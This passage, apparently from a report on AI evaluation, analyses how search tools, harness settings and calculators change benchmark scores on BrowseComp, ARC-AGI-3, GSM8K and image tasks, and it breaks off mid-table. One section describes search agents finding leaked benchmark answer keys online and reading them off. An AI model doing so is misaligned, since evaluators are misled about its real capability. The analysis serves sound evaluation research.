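BrowseComp is a benchmark for search agents, on which the two parts depend on each other much more. OpenAI released it in April 2025. It has 1,266 questions, which people wrote so that the answers would be hard to find but short and easy to check, as *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) explains. OpenAI's launch results included these four scores:

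| | Without browsing | With browsing |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker reasoning | 0.6% (GPT-4o) | 1.9% (GPT-4o) |
| Stronger reasoning | 9.9% (o1) | 51.5% (Deep Research) |

Browsing alone added 1.3 points and stronger reasoning alone added 9.3, which sum to 10.6, but the two together added 50.9. Even if browsing had tripled o1's score, as it tripled GPT-4o's, the result would have been only about 31%.

A simple calculation suggests why the gains don't simply add together. Suppose a question takes five searches, each of which depends on the one before. An agent that gets each step right half the time will finish about 3% of the time, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish 59% of the time. A browser therefore helps the first agent little, but the second needs one unless it remembers the facts. Without browsing, o1 still found about a tenth of the answers by reasoning from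 memory.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Deep Research ran on a version of o3, a later model than o1, and OpenAI had trained it on data meant to make it good at this kind of task, so comparing it with o1 doesn't isolate the effect of browsing. The question writers also checked that ChatGPT couldn't answer their questions with or without browsing, so GPT-4o's scores were bound to be close to zero. They ran the same check on an early version of Deep Research, which may have lowered Deep Research's score too. A later section discusses how to divide a joint gain like this one between a model and its harness.

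### When an agent finds the answer key

A search engine can also supply the answers to the test. Many benchmarks are public, and copies of their questions circulate on data repositories, exam-preparation sites and forums. An agent that finds a copy may read off the answer, which researchers call search-time contamination. The tool then supplies all of the capability, so a correct answer is not evidence of how the agent would do on a new question.

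Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied this with Tongyi DeepResearch, an open search agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical and biological questions. They recorded every page it visited and had another model check whether the page contained both the question and its answer. On MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams, the agent's provisional answer was correct 7.7% of the time just before it found such a page and 89.7% of the time just after. (The first figure is somewhat too low, because it counts a missing provisional answer as wrong.)

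Wang and colleagues also ran the agent with search turned off, so their figures can be used to estimate roughly how much contamination could matter. The table compares the number of extra questions the agent solved with search to the number whose answers it found online.

| Test | Questions | Without search | With search | Extra questions solved | Answers found online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 89.0% | 91.3% | 29 | 34 |
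| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 72.5% | 87.3% | 311 | 507 |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 28.5% | 40.6% | 298 | 23 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (part) | 149 | 15.4% | 24.8% | 14 | 3 |

Contamination could account for the entire gain on MedQA, but for less than a tenth of the gain on MedXpertQA, a newer and harder test. MedMCQA is harder to judge. The agent found nearly a quarter of the answers online, but it still scored about 85% on the remaining questions, so search probably helped in legitimate ways too.

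Finding an answer through search doesn't always change the result. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so it could have answered nearly all of them anyway. The contamination rate is therefore a poor estimate of how much a score is inflated.

Blocking the source is a more direct test. Han, Mankikar and colleagues tried this in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025). For about 3% of the questions in three benchmarks, the agents they tested found copies of the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data. Blocking the site lowered accuracy on those questions by about 15%, or less than half a percentage point over a whole benchmark. But Wang and colleagues found leaked answers on many kinds of sites, so agents may still find them elsewhere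 when one site is blocked.

### Humanity's Last Exam with and without search

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions that experts in many subjects wrote to test the limits of AI models. Search raises scores on it considerably. Wang and colleagues cite xAI's Grok 4 (2025), which scored 25.4% without web access and 38.6% with it.

In their own test of Tongyi DeepResearch, which covers only 149 biology, medicine and chemistry questions, the agent scored 15.4% with search turned off and 24.8% with it turned on. Its base model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, scored 12.8%. The agent without search did slightly better than its base model, so there is no sign that training with the tool damaged its performance without it. Such damage did occur in the student model that Cheng and colleagues taught to use Python.

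Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination inflated scores on this test by up to 4%. That figure matches the difference between the agent's overall score and its 20.8% on questions for which no search result pointed to a suspicious site. The estimate depends on those 77 questions being as hard as the other 72, and with groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance. A link to a data repository also doesn't show that an answer leaked, and on two of the six tests the agent did worse when such links appeared.

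The estimated gain from search is smaller if leaked answers are excluded. The agent found the answers to three questions online and got all three right. If it would otherwise have missed them, its score would drop from 24.8% to 22.8%, still 7.4 points above its score without search. That leaves about 11 questions on which search helped without giving the answer away. The check for leaked answers may have missed a case or two, since on another of the tests it caught only 83% of the leaks that people had identified. Repeated attempts with search turned off would show how many of the 11 questions the agent could already solve.

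## ARC-AGI-3: the same model with and without its own earlier reasoning

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark made up of unfamiliar games. Before each move, a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens about what the pieces do and what to try next. The harness determines whether that reasoning stays in the model's context for the next move. The same model has scored tens of points higher when the harness kept its reasoning.

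### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026. Its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 turn-based games, of which 25 are public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player is not told the rules or the goal. In one game, "rewinding" creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path, and the player has to work out that ghosts can hold switches open.

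Scores depend on how many actions the model takes compared with a typical human tester. For each level, ARC Prize divides the human's action count by the model's and squares the result. If a person needs 10 actions and the model takes 20, the model scores 25% on that level. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. Only moves in the game count as actions, so reasoning and tool calls don't lower the score.

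A score therefore depends on the number of actions as well as the levels solved. A model that finished every level with a quarter more actions than a person would score only 64%. But the low scores at the benchmark's release did reflect failure to solve levels. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%, although at least two of the ten people who tried each game had finished it.

ARC Prize's official harness, now called the Standard harness, provides no tools. Its prompt includes the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." The model can therefore leave itself notes in its reply, but its private reasoning is not part of the reply.

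### What the model lost between moves

In the spring, ARC Prize studied recorded games to find the causes of these failures. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which GPT-5.5 correctly noticed that two objects moved as mirror images. Instead of building on this, the model went on to compare the game to Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize concluded that GPT-5.5 had trouble turning its observations into a theory. Opus 4.7 instead often settled on a wrong theory and stuck to it.

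OpenAI later found that the harness contributed to similar failures by a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. For example, the model might work out that one key rotates a block and that the block has to match a shape in the corner, but reply with only the key and a few words. At the next move, it would see a record of its actions and those few words, and would have to work out the rest again.

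The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A single board takes at least 4,096 characters, so at most 42 boards fit. In a game that takes hundreds of actions, the model would lose the record of the early moves from which it learned the rules.

OpenAI changed both settings. With *retained reasoning*, the model's private reasoning stays in the context window from one move to the next. With *compaction*, a summary replaces the older part of a conversation that has grown too long. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

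The drop in tokens supports OpenAI's explanation, because a model that retains its earlier conclusions doesn't need to derive them again at every move. However, OpenAI reports no score for either setting alone, so it is unclear how much each contributed. OpenAI was also testing its own product, and it used the easier public games.

### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

ARC Prize has since run this kind of comparison itself, on 55 non-public games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) gives the scores of the newer model with the Standard harness and with a "Provider Adapter" harness, which preserves the model's reasoning and uses compaction. Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

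| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The adapter runs also cost less at every effort level. At maximum effort, they cost about $17,300, compared with $26,100 for the Standard harness.

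Most of the gap probably comes from games that Astra finished only with the adapter. ARC Prize counts 167 pairs of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses. If Astra played all 80 public and semi-private games at all six effort levels, there were 480 pairs in total. The adapter's scores imply that Astra finished nearly every game with it, so Astra would have left about two thirds of the pairs unfinished with the Standard harness.

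This looks like elicitation. As ARC Prize describes it, the adapter preserves work that the model has already done, like the notes file in the first example of elicited capability. It doesn't explain the rules or plan a route. Astra can also replace some of that work when the harness discards it. At maximum effort, it recovers much of the lost score, perhaps because it reasons longer at each move or writes better notes. Its notes in the Standard harness were unusually dense, with an invented shorthand in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" records two steps of a plan.

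Nobody outside OpenAI can read the reasoning that the adapter preserves. ARC Prize calls this state opaque, and *ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges that a model may use tools behind its provider's interface without the tester knowing. If the preserved state included the output of a hidden program, or if a different model wrote the summaries, part of the gain would be supplied rather than elicited. There is no evidence of either, but to rule them out, researchers would need a model whose full context they can inspect.

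The bottom row of the table is also puzzling, because the adapter raises the score by 61.5 points even though there should be little private reasoning to preserve with reasoning effort set to "none". Either compaction accounts for most of the gain, or the setting doesn't turn off everything that the adapter keeps. In the Standard harness, "none" also scores twice as high as "low". Perhaps Astra reasons in its visible reply at "none", and the harness carries that reply forward, while at "low" it reasons privately and that reasoning is lost. Comparing the length of its replies at the two settings would be a simple way to check this.

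### Comparing one model with another

When OpenAI released Astra, many people compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. The comparison therefore credits the new model with a gain that came partly from the harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scores 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%. Sol would probably also have scored higher with the adapter, since similar settings nearly tripled its score on the public games.

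An earlier comparison had two such problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports for Opus 5. Sol's score came from OpenAI's own harness on the public games, while Opus 5's came from ARC Prize's test on the semi-private games. In the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. If the two settings had raised Sol's semi-private score in the same proportion as its public score, it would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, below Opus 5's 30.2%.

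A higher score with the same harness may have more than one cause. The Decoder suggests that targeted training could explain part of Opus 5's gain, since Anthropic had not disclosed the source of the gain. Such training might teach a model to play games like these without improving its general ability to learn unfamiliar tasks.

### Which harness should count?

ARC Prize prefers a minimal harness for two main reasons. A minimal harness gives every provider's model the same interface, which makes score differences easier to attribute to the models. It also limits how much human problem-solving the designers can build into the software. To show how much a harness can contain, ARC Prize released one that replays recorded human games and scores 100% on the public set. In this report's terms, that harness has a tool-only baseline of 100%, so a model using it would contribute nothing to the score.

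Less extreme harnesses can also help much more in some games than in others. In a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with one developed at Duke University, but in another game it scored 0% both ways. *ARC-AGI-3* presents this as evidence that special harnesses don't carry over to games their designers haven't seen. This is weaker evidence than the paper suggests, because neither game is among the three that it says the designers worked with. But the example does show that a large gain in one game is a poor predictor of the gain in another.

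OpenAI argues that the official harness tested its model under conditions that the model wasn't trained for and that users of ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, don't encounter. OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so removing that reasoning handicaps them, and may handicap some models more than others. A low score can then reflect the harness as much as the model. Retaining the reasoning also adds no knowledge of the benchmark, so ARC Prize's objection to special harnesses doesn't apply.

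François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted this last point. According to The Decoder, he considers it legitimate to use general settings available to every user, but not harnesses built for the benchmark. He acknowledged that using different settings for different providers could make comparisons less equal, but said this was acceptable if the settings and costs were reported clearly. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both harnesses.

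The comparison with people favors OpenAI's position. The human testers had no notepad, but they could remember their plan from one move to the next, so the adapter seems the fairer way to compare a model's play with a person's. The Standard harness measures something narrower, which includes how well a model chooses what to write down for itself. That skill matters whenever an agent's work no longer fits in its context window.

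### When the model writes its own solver

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a harness that saves the game history as well as the model's reasoning. After every action, it logs the action, a summary of the model's plan and the complete resulting board in a file that the model can search with ordinary text tools or Python. In the comparison runs, the same coding agent had no log but could still run Python and write its own notes. On the 25 public games, the log raised scores by an average of 18 points across three models.

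They also gave GPT-5.5 the log with different sets of tools.

| Log | Tools | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No | All | 24.0% |
| Yes | Reading files only | 23.1% |
| Yes | Reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Yes | Reading, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| Yes | All, including writing files | 41.2% |

The model did about as well with a log it could only read as with a full set of tools and no log. It did much better with both. Without a run that had neither, we can't tell whether the benefits of the log and the tools simply add up or depend on each other.

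The log supplies storage. In some games it grew to more than 320,000 lines, far too many for the model to copy forward in its context window. It also preserves details that a summary loses. Fox and colleagues made compaction start at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000, so the model had to rely on summaries sooner. The score without the log fell, while the score with the log stayed about the same (41.2% before the change and 44.3% after). Compaction is better than deleting old messages, but it still discards information that can matter later.

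Python supplies computation, though the model has to write the programs. In one game, the player moves two blocks through a maze at once. GPT-5.5 wrote a simulator of the game and then a breadth-first search, a program that tries all routes of one move, then all routes of two moves, and so on. The search found routes of more than 50 actions. With the log, the model scored 100% in all five runs, compared with an average of 34.2% without it. The model had Python in both cases, so Python alone can't explain the difference. The log probably helped the model get the simulator right, since the model could check the simulator's predictions against every move it had made.

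The scoring rule also favors this approach because it counts only moves made in the game. A program can try thousands of routes in a simulator without adding to the model's count, whereas every step a person takes on a wrong route is counted.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in the PRO-LONG harness but did not publish a score. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find its way around. It then added programs for combat and for moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize credits such results to the model and its tools jointly, and notes that its human testers had no code interpreter or scratchpad. Joint credit seems right because Astra discovered the rules and expressed them in code, which is elicited capability, while the computer carried out the search.

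These scores aren't comparable with the official ones, because the public games are easier and Fox and colleagues allowed up to 500 actions per game. Two of the three models also came out after the benchmark, so the games could have been in their training data. That matters less when comparing the same model with and without the log. Results also varied widely between runs. GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2%, but its score rises to 60.1% if only the best of five runs on each game is counted.

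A second test suggests that a record of past play becomes more useful as it grows. Fox and colleagues had GPT-5.6 play five games in a row of NetHack, a computer game in which death is permanent, with and without a log of its play. The log gave it only a modest advantage in the first game. After five games, its best scores averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. A score is an estimate of how often a human player who had got that far would go on to win. NetHack's rules and monsters are widely documented, so the model probably knew much about the game already. From the log, it could learn what had gone wrong in its earlier attempts.

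### Tools that the model runs itself

A tool can also improve a model's results without memory or outside software. Researchers gave GPT-4.1 a small set of "cognitive tools" for mathematics, each a specific reasoning operation. When the model called one, the harness had the same model carry it out. GPT-4.1's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 32% to 53%, or about six more problems out of 30, which put it ahead of o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model.

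No other program did any of the mathematics, so GPT-4.1 did the computation that solved the extra problems. The tools added a human-designed division of the work and extra calls to the model. A fair baseline would allow GPT-4.1 the same number of tokens without the tools. If it still scored 32%, the benefit would come from how the tools organize its reasoning rather than from the additional reasoning.

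By contrast, some harnesses used for Pokémon games in 2025 did part of the playing. They gave the model a text map of the area and a tool that found a path to a chosen square. The map supplied information that the model might have misread from the screen, and the path-finding tool supplied the search for a route. A model that finished the game with this help showed that it could choose goals and keep to a plan, but not that it could find its own way around.

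By July 2026, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed with a vision-only harness. This shows that a model no longer needs a map and a path-finding tool to finish such a game. It doesn't show how much capability those tools supplied to earlier models, because the model changed along with the harness. FireRed is more than twenty years old, and players have published detailed guides to it, so the model may have remembered where to go. OpenAI also says that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomized daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game it can't have memorized because it came out after the model's training data ended. But that run used Codex, so it doesn't test the model without tools.

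## Dummy calculators and redundant image tools

When a model gets a tool, the harness adds a description of the tool to the prompt, the model has to write its calls in a fixed format, and each result interrupts its reasoning. A tool gap measures the combined effect of the tool and these changes, so even a useful tool can have a negative gap if the changes do enough harm. Three papers from 2026 try to separate these effects by removing or replacing one part at a time.

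### A calculator that returns nothing

In *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026), Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini on 500 questions from GSM8K, the grade-school word problems that Gao and colleagues used. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the model must find the total. The researchers made four more versions of each question by adding distracting sentences, which might give useless background about selling clips, describe someone else's sales, restate the facts in other words, or hedge them with words such as "reportedly".

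Each model answered all 2,500 versions under four conditions:

1. With *plain reasoning*, it had no tool and wrote out its steps.
2. With *tool formatting*, the prompt followed the style of a tool-using prompt, but there was still no tool.
3. With a *dummy tool*, it could call a calculator, but the harness replaced the result with a stub that contained no answer.
4. With the *real calculator*, it got the result of each calculation.

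| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 85.44% | 91.40% | 90.72% |
| Tool formatting | 84.84% | 78.56% | 86.76% |
| Dummy tool | 30.64% | 50.92% | 48.84% |
| Real calculator | 52.08% | 75.76% | 76.60% |

Each condition adds one thing to the one before it, so the differences between them add up to the tool gap. For Qwen3-4B, the sum is

−0.60 (formatting) − 54.20 (making calls) + 21.44 (real results) = −33.36.

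The model scores 21 points higher with the real calculator than with the dummy, but 33 points lower than with no tool. Zhang and colleagues use the term "tool-use tax" for the loss from formatting and tool calls.

On the original questions, which contain no distracting sentences, Qwen3-4B scored 91.0% with plain reasoning and 51.2% with the calculator. The distracting sentences are therefore not the main cause of the gap.

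### Is the dummy a fair placebo?

A placebo works in a drug trial because patients can't tell it from the drug, but a calculator that returns no answer is plainly broken. The prompt made this worse by telling the model to use the calculator for all arithmetic and not to compute anything in its head, so a model that obeyed could not finish the problem. The 54 points therefore include losses caused by obeying the prompt. A fairer dummy would report that the calculator was unavailable and tell the model to work out the answer itself.

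A different dummy would divide the loss differently. If Qwen3-4B had scored 60% with a fairer dummy, making calls would have lowered its score by about 25 points, and the real results would have appeared to lower it by another 8. The total loss would still be 33 points, because it depends only on the first and last conditions.

That loss is real, but the prompts suggest it has as much to do with written reasoning as with tools. The plain-reasoning prompt required the model to write its calculation step by step before anything else, while the calculator prompt required the final answer first and a brief explanation after it. Qwen3-4B made only 1.4 calls per question on average, and in 58% of its failures it had completed too few calculations to reach the answer. Codex had a similar problem when Gao and colleagues made it state a program's result immediately.

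Zhang and colleagues' attempt to reduce the loss supports this explanation. They trained a small program to detect when the model was about to answer too early and make it use the calculator again. On separate test questions, this raised Qwen3-4B's score from 50.6% to 69.1%. When the harness also prompted the model to reason in words before the next call, the score rose to 74.9%, recovering about three quarters of the loss. The same method recovered less than a quarter of the loss for Qwen3-32B, which loses more to the formatting.

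The models were small and the arithmetic was easy, so the calculator could supply little. It would probably have contributed much more with GSM-Hard's seven-digit numbers, and the gap might then have been positive despite the same losses from formatting and calls.

### When the tool returns the right answer

An oracle condition replaces one part of the process with a perfect version to measure how much that part limits the score. Zhang and colleagues used two oracle conditions. In one, the calculator returned the correct final answer to the problem, whatever calculation the model had asked for. In the other, the model used the real calculator but received the problem without the distracting sentences.

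| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real calculator | 52.08% | 75.76% | 76.60% |
| Calculator returns the final answer | 89.20% | 93.40% | 82.24% |
| Clean problem, real calculator | 52.48% | 79.72% | 76.00% |

Removing the distractors made little difference, but returning the answer helped a lot. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the problem is mainly the chain of calculations. But this oracle also spares the model from planning which numbers to combine, so the result doesn't show whether the model fails because of bad calculator calls or bad plans.

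GPT-4.1-mini still failed on almost 18% of the questions when the calculator gave it the answer, and did worse than with no tool. The oracle's design may be partly responsible because, like the dummy, it can mislead a model that follows the prompt. The prompt allowed the model to calculate one step at a time. In the clips problem, a model that asked for 48 ÷ 2 would get back 72, the final answer, and might then add April's 48 clips to it.

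### Capability overlap

Zhang and colleagues also asked whether the calculator helped on questions that the models could already solve. They took the questions that a model answered correctly with the real calculator but not with the dummy, and calculated the share it also solved with plain reasoning. They call this share *capability overlap*. A high overlap suggests that the tool mostly repeats what the model can do alone.

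They ran the same test on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several passages. There, the models also had tools for searching and reading sentences.

| Test and model | Solved with the real tool but not the dummy | Also solved by plain reasoning | Overlap | Plain reasoning on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 673 | 603 | 89.6% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 669 | 629 | 94.0% | 91.4% |
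| GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini | 780 | 744 | 95.4% | 90.7% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-4B | 332 | 292 | 88.0% | 74.8% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-32B | 58 | 39 | 67.2% | 84.2% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 57 | 32 | 56.1% | 87.1% |

The last column is needed to interpret the overlap. Qwen3-4B solved 85% of all GSM8K questions with plain reasoning, so a random selection of questions would have an overlap of about 85%. The observed 89.6% is only slightly higher.

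The overlap also depends on how much the dummy hurts performance. On GSM8K, the dummy made the models fail many questions they could otherwise solve, and these were then counted as questions the real calculator helped with. On HotpotQA, the dummy lowered the two larger models' scores by less than two points. The few questions they failed with it were probably hard ones that plain reasoning would often miss too. The lower overlap on HotpotQA may therefore reflect a less harmful dummy as much as a more useful tool.

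Comparing the real calculator with plain reasoning avoids this problem. Zhang and colleagues' figures imply that Qwen3-4B solved about 117 of the 2,500 versions only with the calculator and about 951 only without it. For GPT-4.1-mini, the numbers were about 55 and 408. So the calculator may have supplied something the models lacked on 2% to 5% of the versions, though they might have solved some of those with a second attempt at plain reasoning.

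### Image agents with their tools removed

*With Tools or Because of Tools?* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses solved sets to study Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two agents that answer questions about images. Both agents write code, for example to crop an image or calculate a value, and an interpreter runs it. In the paper's opening example, an agent is asked what a glove in a picture of street food is made of. It writes a program that only displays the original picture again, then answers correctly. A model without tools also answers correctly.

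Guo and colleagues compared five settings on 15 benchmarks, which cover photographs, text in images, charts and visual mathematics:

- The *tool-enabled* agent runs as its developers released it.
- The *tool-free* agent is the same model, with a prompt that forbids code.
- The *pure-text* model learned from data in DeepEyesV2's training pool, after Guo and colleagues had removed the tool calls from the worked solutions.
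- The *call-only* setting keeps the code the agent wrote but deletes what the interpreter returned, and the agent then gives its final answer.
- The *result-only* setting keeps what the interpreter returned but deletes the call.

The tool-free agent or the pure-text model also solved 93.2% of the questions that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%. Both figures count a question if either of the two models solved it. Counting only the tool-free agent, the paper's results for each benchmark imply an overlap of about 85% for DeepEyesV2 and 91% for Thyme.

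DeepEyesV2 called a tool on nearly every question, 28,144 in all. Compared with the tool-free agent, the outcomes were as follows:

| | Right with tools | Wrong with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Right without tools | 52.3% | 9.4% |
| Wrong without tools | 9.3% | 29.0% |

With tools, the agent corrected about 2,600 answers and spoiled about as many, so the overall tool gap was almost zero. Tools raised the score on TreeBench, a test of detailed visual reasoning, from 33.1% to 41.5%, but lowered it on WeMath from 43.1% to 37.8%. However, the pure-text model scored 42.2% on TreeBench, so a model of this size can reach that level without tools.

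On some mathematics tests, the tools mainly saved tokens. DeepEyesV2 scored about 28% on MathVision with or without tools, but it wrote 904 tokens per question with them and 1,626 without. The code supplied little capability here, because the agent could replace it by writing more within its token budget. On V*, which tests small details in large photographs, the agent instead wrote 354 tokens with tools and 56 without, and scored 82.2% and 80.6% respectively.

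Guo and colleagues also had another model judge what each tool call contributed, and checked 40% of its labels by hand. A call counted as a genuine contribution if it returned new, correct information that the agent used properly. The tool-free DeepEyesV2 solved 59.7% of the questions with such calls, close to the 61.7% it solved of all the questions where the agent called a tool. Genuine contributions were therefore about as common on questions the agent could solve without tools as on questions it couldn't.

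Other researchers have found that models are poor judges of when a tool is worth using. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), models did not reliably make fewer calls as the stated cost per call rose. *ToolGate* (2026) reports that asking an image agent to say whether a call was worthwhile led to more calls and much lower accuracy.

### Keeping the call or keeping the result

The last two settings test whether the tool call or its result matters more to DeepEyesV2 by deleting one or the other. Deleting the call did more damage, whereas deleting the result should have done more if the model relied on what the interpreter returned.

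| DeepEyesV2 | Full tool use | Call only | Result only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA | 88.1% | 87.1% | 80.2% |
| MathVerse | 52.2% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| TreeBench | 41.5% | 39.0% | 34.1% |
| V* | 82.2% | 83.8% | 81.7% |

Guo and colleagues conclude that much of the behavior attributed to tool use depends on the format of the call. But a call also has content. A program that subtracts two angles from 180 degrees contains the angles the agent read from the diagram and its plan for using them, so the agent has done most of the work before the interpreter runs and can do the subtraction itself. Deleting the call removes the angles and the plan and leaves a number with no explanation, which probably also confuses the agent.

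The call-only scores are therefore better evidence about the interpreter than the result-only scores. On ChartQA, deleting the results lowered the score by one point, so the interpreter supplied very little. On MathVerse, it lowered the score by about four points, which suggests some of the calculations were too hard for the agent to do reliably in its final answer.

### What a second run would change

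Two runs of the same agent with the same tools would not solve exactly the same questions. Without knowing how much they differ, we can't tell how many of DeepEyesV2's corrections and spoiled answers came from its tools. Guo and colleagues repeated their evaluations and report that scores varied by at most 1.3 points, but a score can stay stable even when many individual answers change from right to wrong and from wrong to right. They don't report how much the sets of solved questions overlapped between runs.

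Thyme's results allow a rough estimate of how much scores vary between runs, because it called a tool on only about 3% of the questions. It never called one on LogicVista, a set of 447 visual logic problems, so the call-only and result-only settings had nothing to delete there. Its score still varied, from 48.3% with full tool use to 50.6% in the call-only setting and 47.2% in the result-only setting. Unless the runs differed in some other way, these differences are ordinary variation.

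The same comparison is possible across all six mathematics and logic benchmarks, where Thyme called a tool on fewer than 1% of the questions. Its original and result-only answers were either both right or both wrong on 89.6% of the questions. Thyme solved about half of all the questions. If half of the mismatches were gains and half were losses, a second run would miss about 11% of the questions the first run solved.

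Without tools, DeepEyesV2 missed about 22% of the questions in these benchmarks that it had solved with tools. If the two agents vary equally from run to run, about half of those misses would have happened even with tools. Chance adds roughly equally to the number of answers that tools appear to correct and the number they appear to spoil, so it largely cancels out of the difference. The conclusion that the tools brought DeepEyesV2 no net gain is therefore safer than any claim about how often they helped or hurt it.

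Chance also accounts for most of the roughly 1,460 questions that Thyme solved only with tools enabled, since it called a tool on only about 36 of them. Thyme's 96.0% overlap therefore mostly reflects how much its answers vary and is weak evidence about its tools.

### Four ways a tool can change a score

In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how these gains and losses change as a model learns to use crop-and-zoom, a tool that returns an enlarged part of an image. Their method, Measure-Explain-Diagnose, is based on a simple identity.

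Let S be the questions a model solves without the tool and F the questions it fails. Its accuracy without the tool is P(S), the share of questions in S. Its accuracy with the tool available is

P(F) × P(right | F) + P(S) × P(right | S),

where "right" means right with the tool available. Subtracting P(S) gives the tool gap:

tool gap = P(F) × P(right | F) − P(S) × P(wrong | S).

The first term counts the questions gained, and the second counts the questions lost. In both groups, the model may or may not have called the tool, so each term splits in two:

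tool gap = call gain + no-call gain − call harm − no-call harm.

A no-call gain or harm is a change on a question where the tool was available but the model didn't use it. The tool's description in the prompt may have caused the change. Each of the four terms is the product of three quantities. The call gain, for example, is the share of questions the model fails without the tool, times how often it calls the tool on those questions, times how often it is then right.

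In an invented example, a model solves 60 of 100 questions without the tool. With the tool available, the model calls it on 25 of the 40 questions it had failed and gets 8 of those 25 right. The call gain is 0.40 × 25/40 × 8/25 = 0.08, or 8 questions. The model also gets 2 of the other 15 right without calling the tool. Of the 60 it had solved, it now gets 3 wrong after a call and 2 wrong without one. The table shows these figures beside an invented result for the same model after training.

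| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without the tool | 60 | 70 |
| Call gain | +8 | +6 |
| No-call gain | +2 | +1 |
| Call harm | −3 | −1 |
| No-call harm | −2 | −1 |
| Tool gap | +5 | +5 |
| Solved with the tool available | 65 | 75 |

The score with the tool rises by 10 points, but the tool gap hasn't changed, so the whole improvement comes from what the model can do without the tool. Using the tool now causes fewer errors, but it also corrects fewer. The higher score therefore doesn't show that the model has learned to use the tool.

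The identity is bookkeeping and doesn't establish causes. A question that a model answers correctly after a call counts towards the call gain even if the correct answer was due to the change of prompt or to chance.

### What crop-and-zoom training improved

Ma and colleagues trained two small vision models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, with reinforcement learning and tested them at regular intervals on six benchmarks of fine visual detail. Only Qwen3-VL had previously been trained with crop-and-zoom. The harm from the tool fell during training in both models. Qwen2.5-VL's call gain rose and then leveled off, while Qwen3-VL's declined, much as in the invented example.

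Call gain can fall even when a model isn't getting worse at using the tool, because as the model learns to solve more questions alone, fewer are left for the tool to help with, and those are the harder ones. Ma and colleagues therefore also tracked the fixed group of questions that each model had failed without the tool before training. As training went on, calls succeeded much more often on this group, but hardly more often on the questions that the model still couldn't solve alone.

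To summarize the changes, they calculated a *tool share*. They added up the size of the changes in the tool gap over training, did the same for tool-free accuracy, and divided the first sum by the total of the two. The tool share was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL, so most of the change was in what the models could do without the tool.

The calculation behind these figures ignores whether a change is up or down, so they aren't shares of the final improvement. Qwen3-VL's tool gap shrank during training, so its 0.22 measures a change that held back its score with the tool. The tool share also doesn't measure how useful the tool is at any one time. A model whose tool gap stayed at 30 points throughout training would have a tool share of zero.

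Stronger evidence comes from a control in which Ma and colleagues repeated the training without the tool, then compared the models' accuracy in tests where none of them had the tool.

| Final accuracy without the tool | Trained with the tool | Trained without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.636 | 0.644 |
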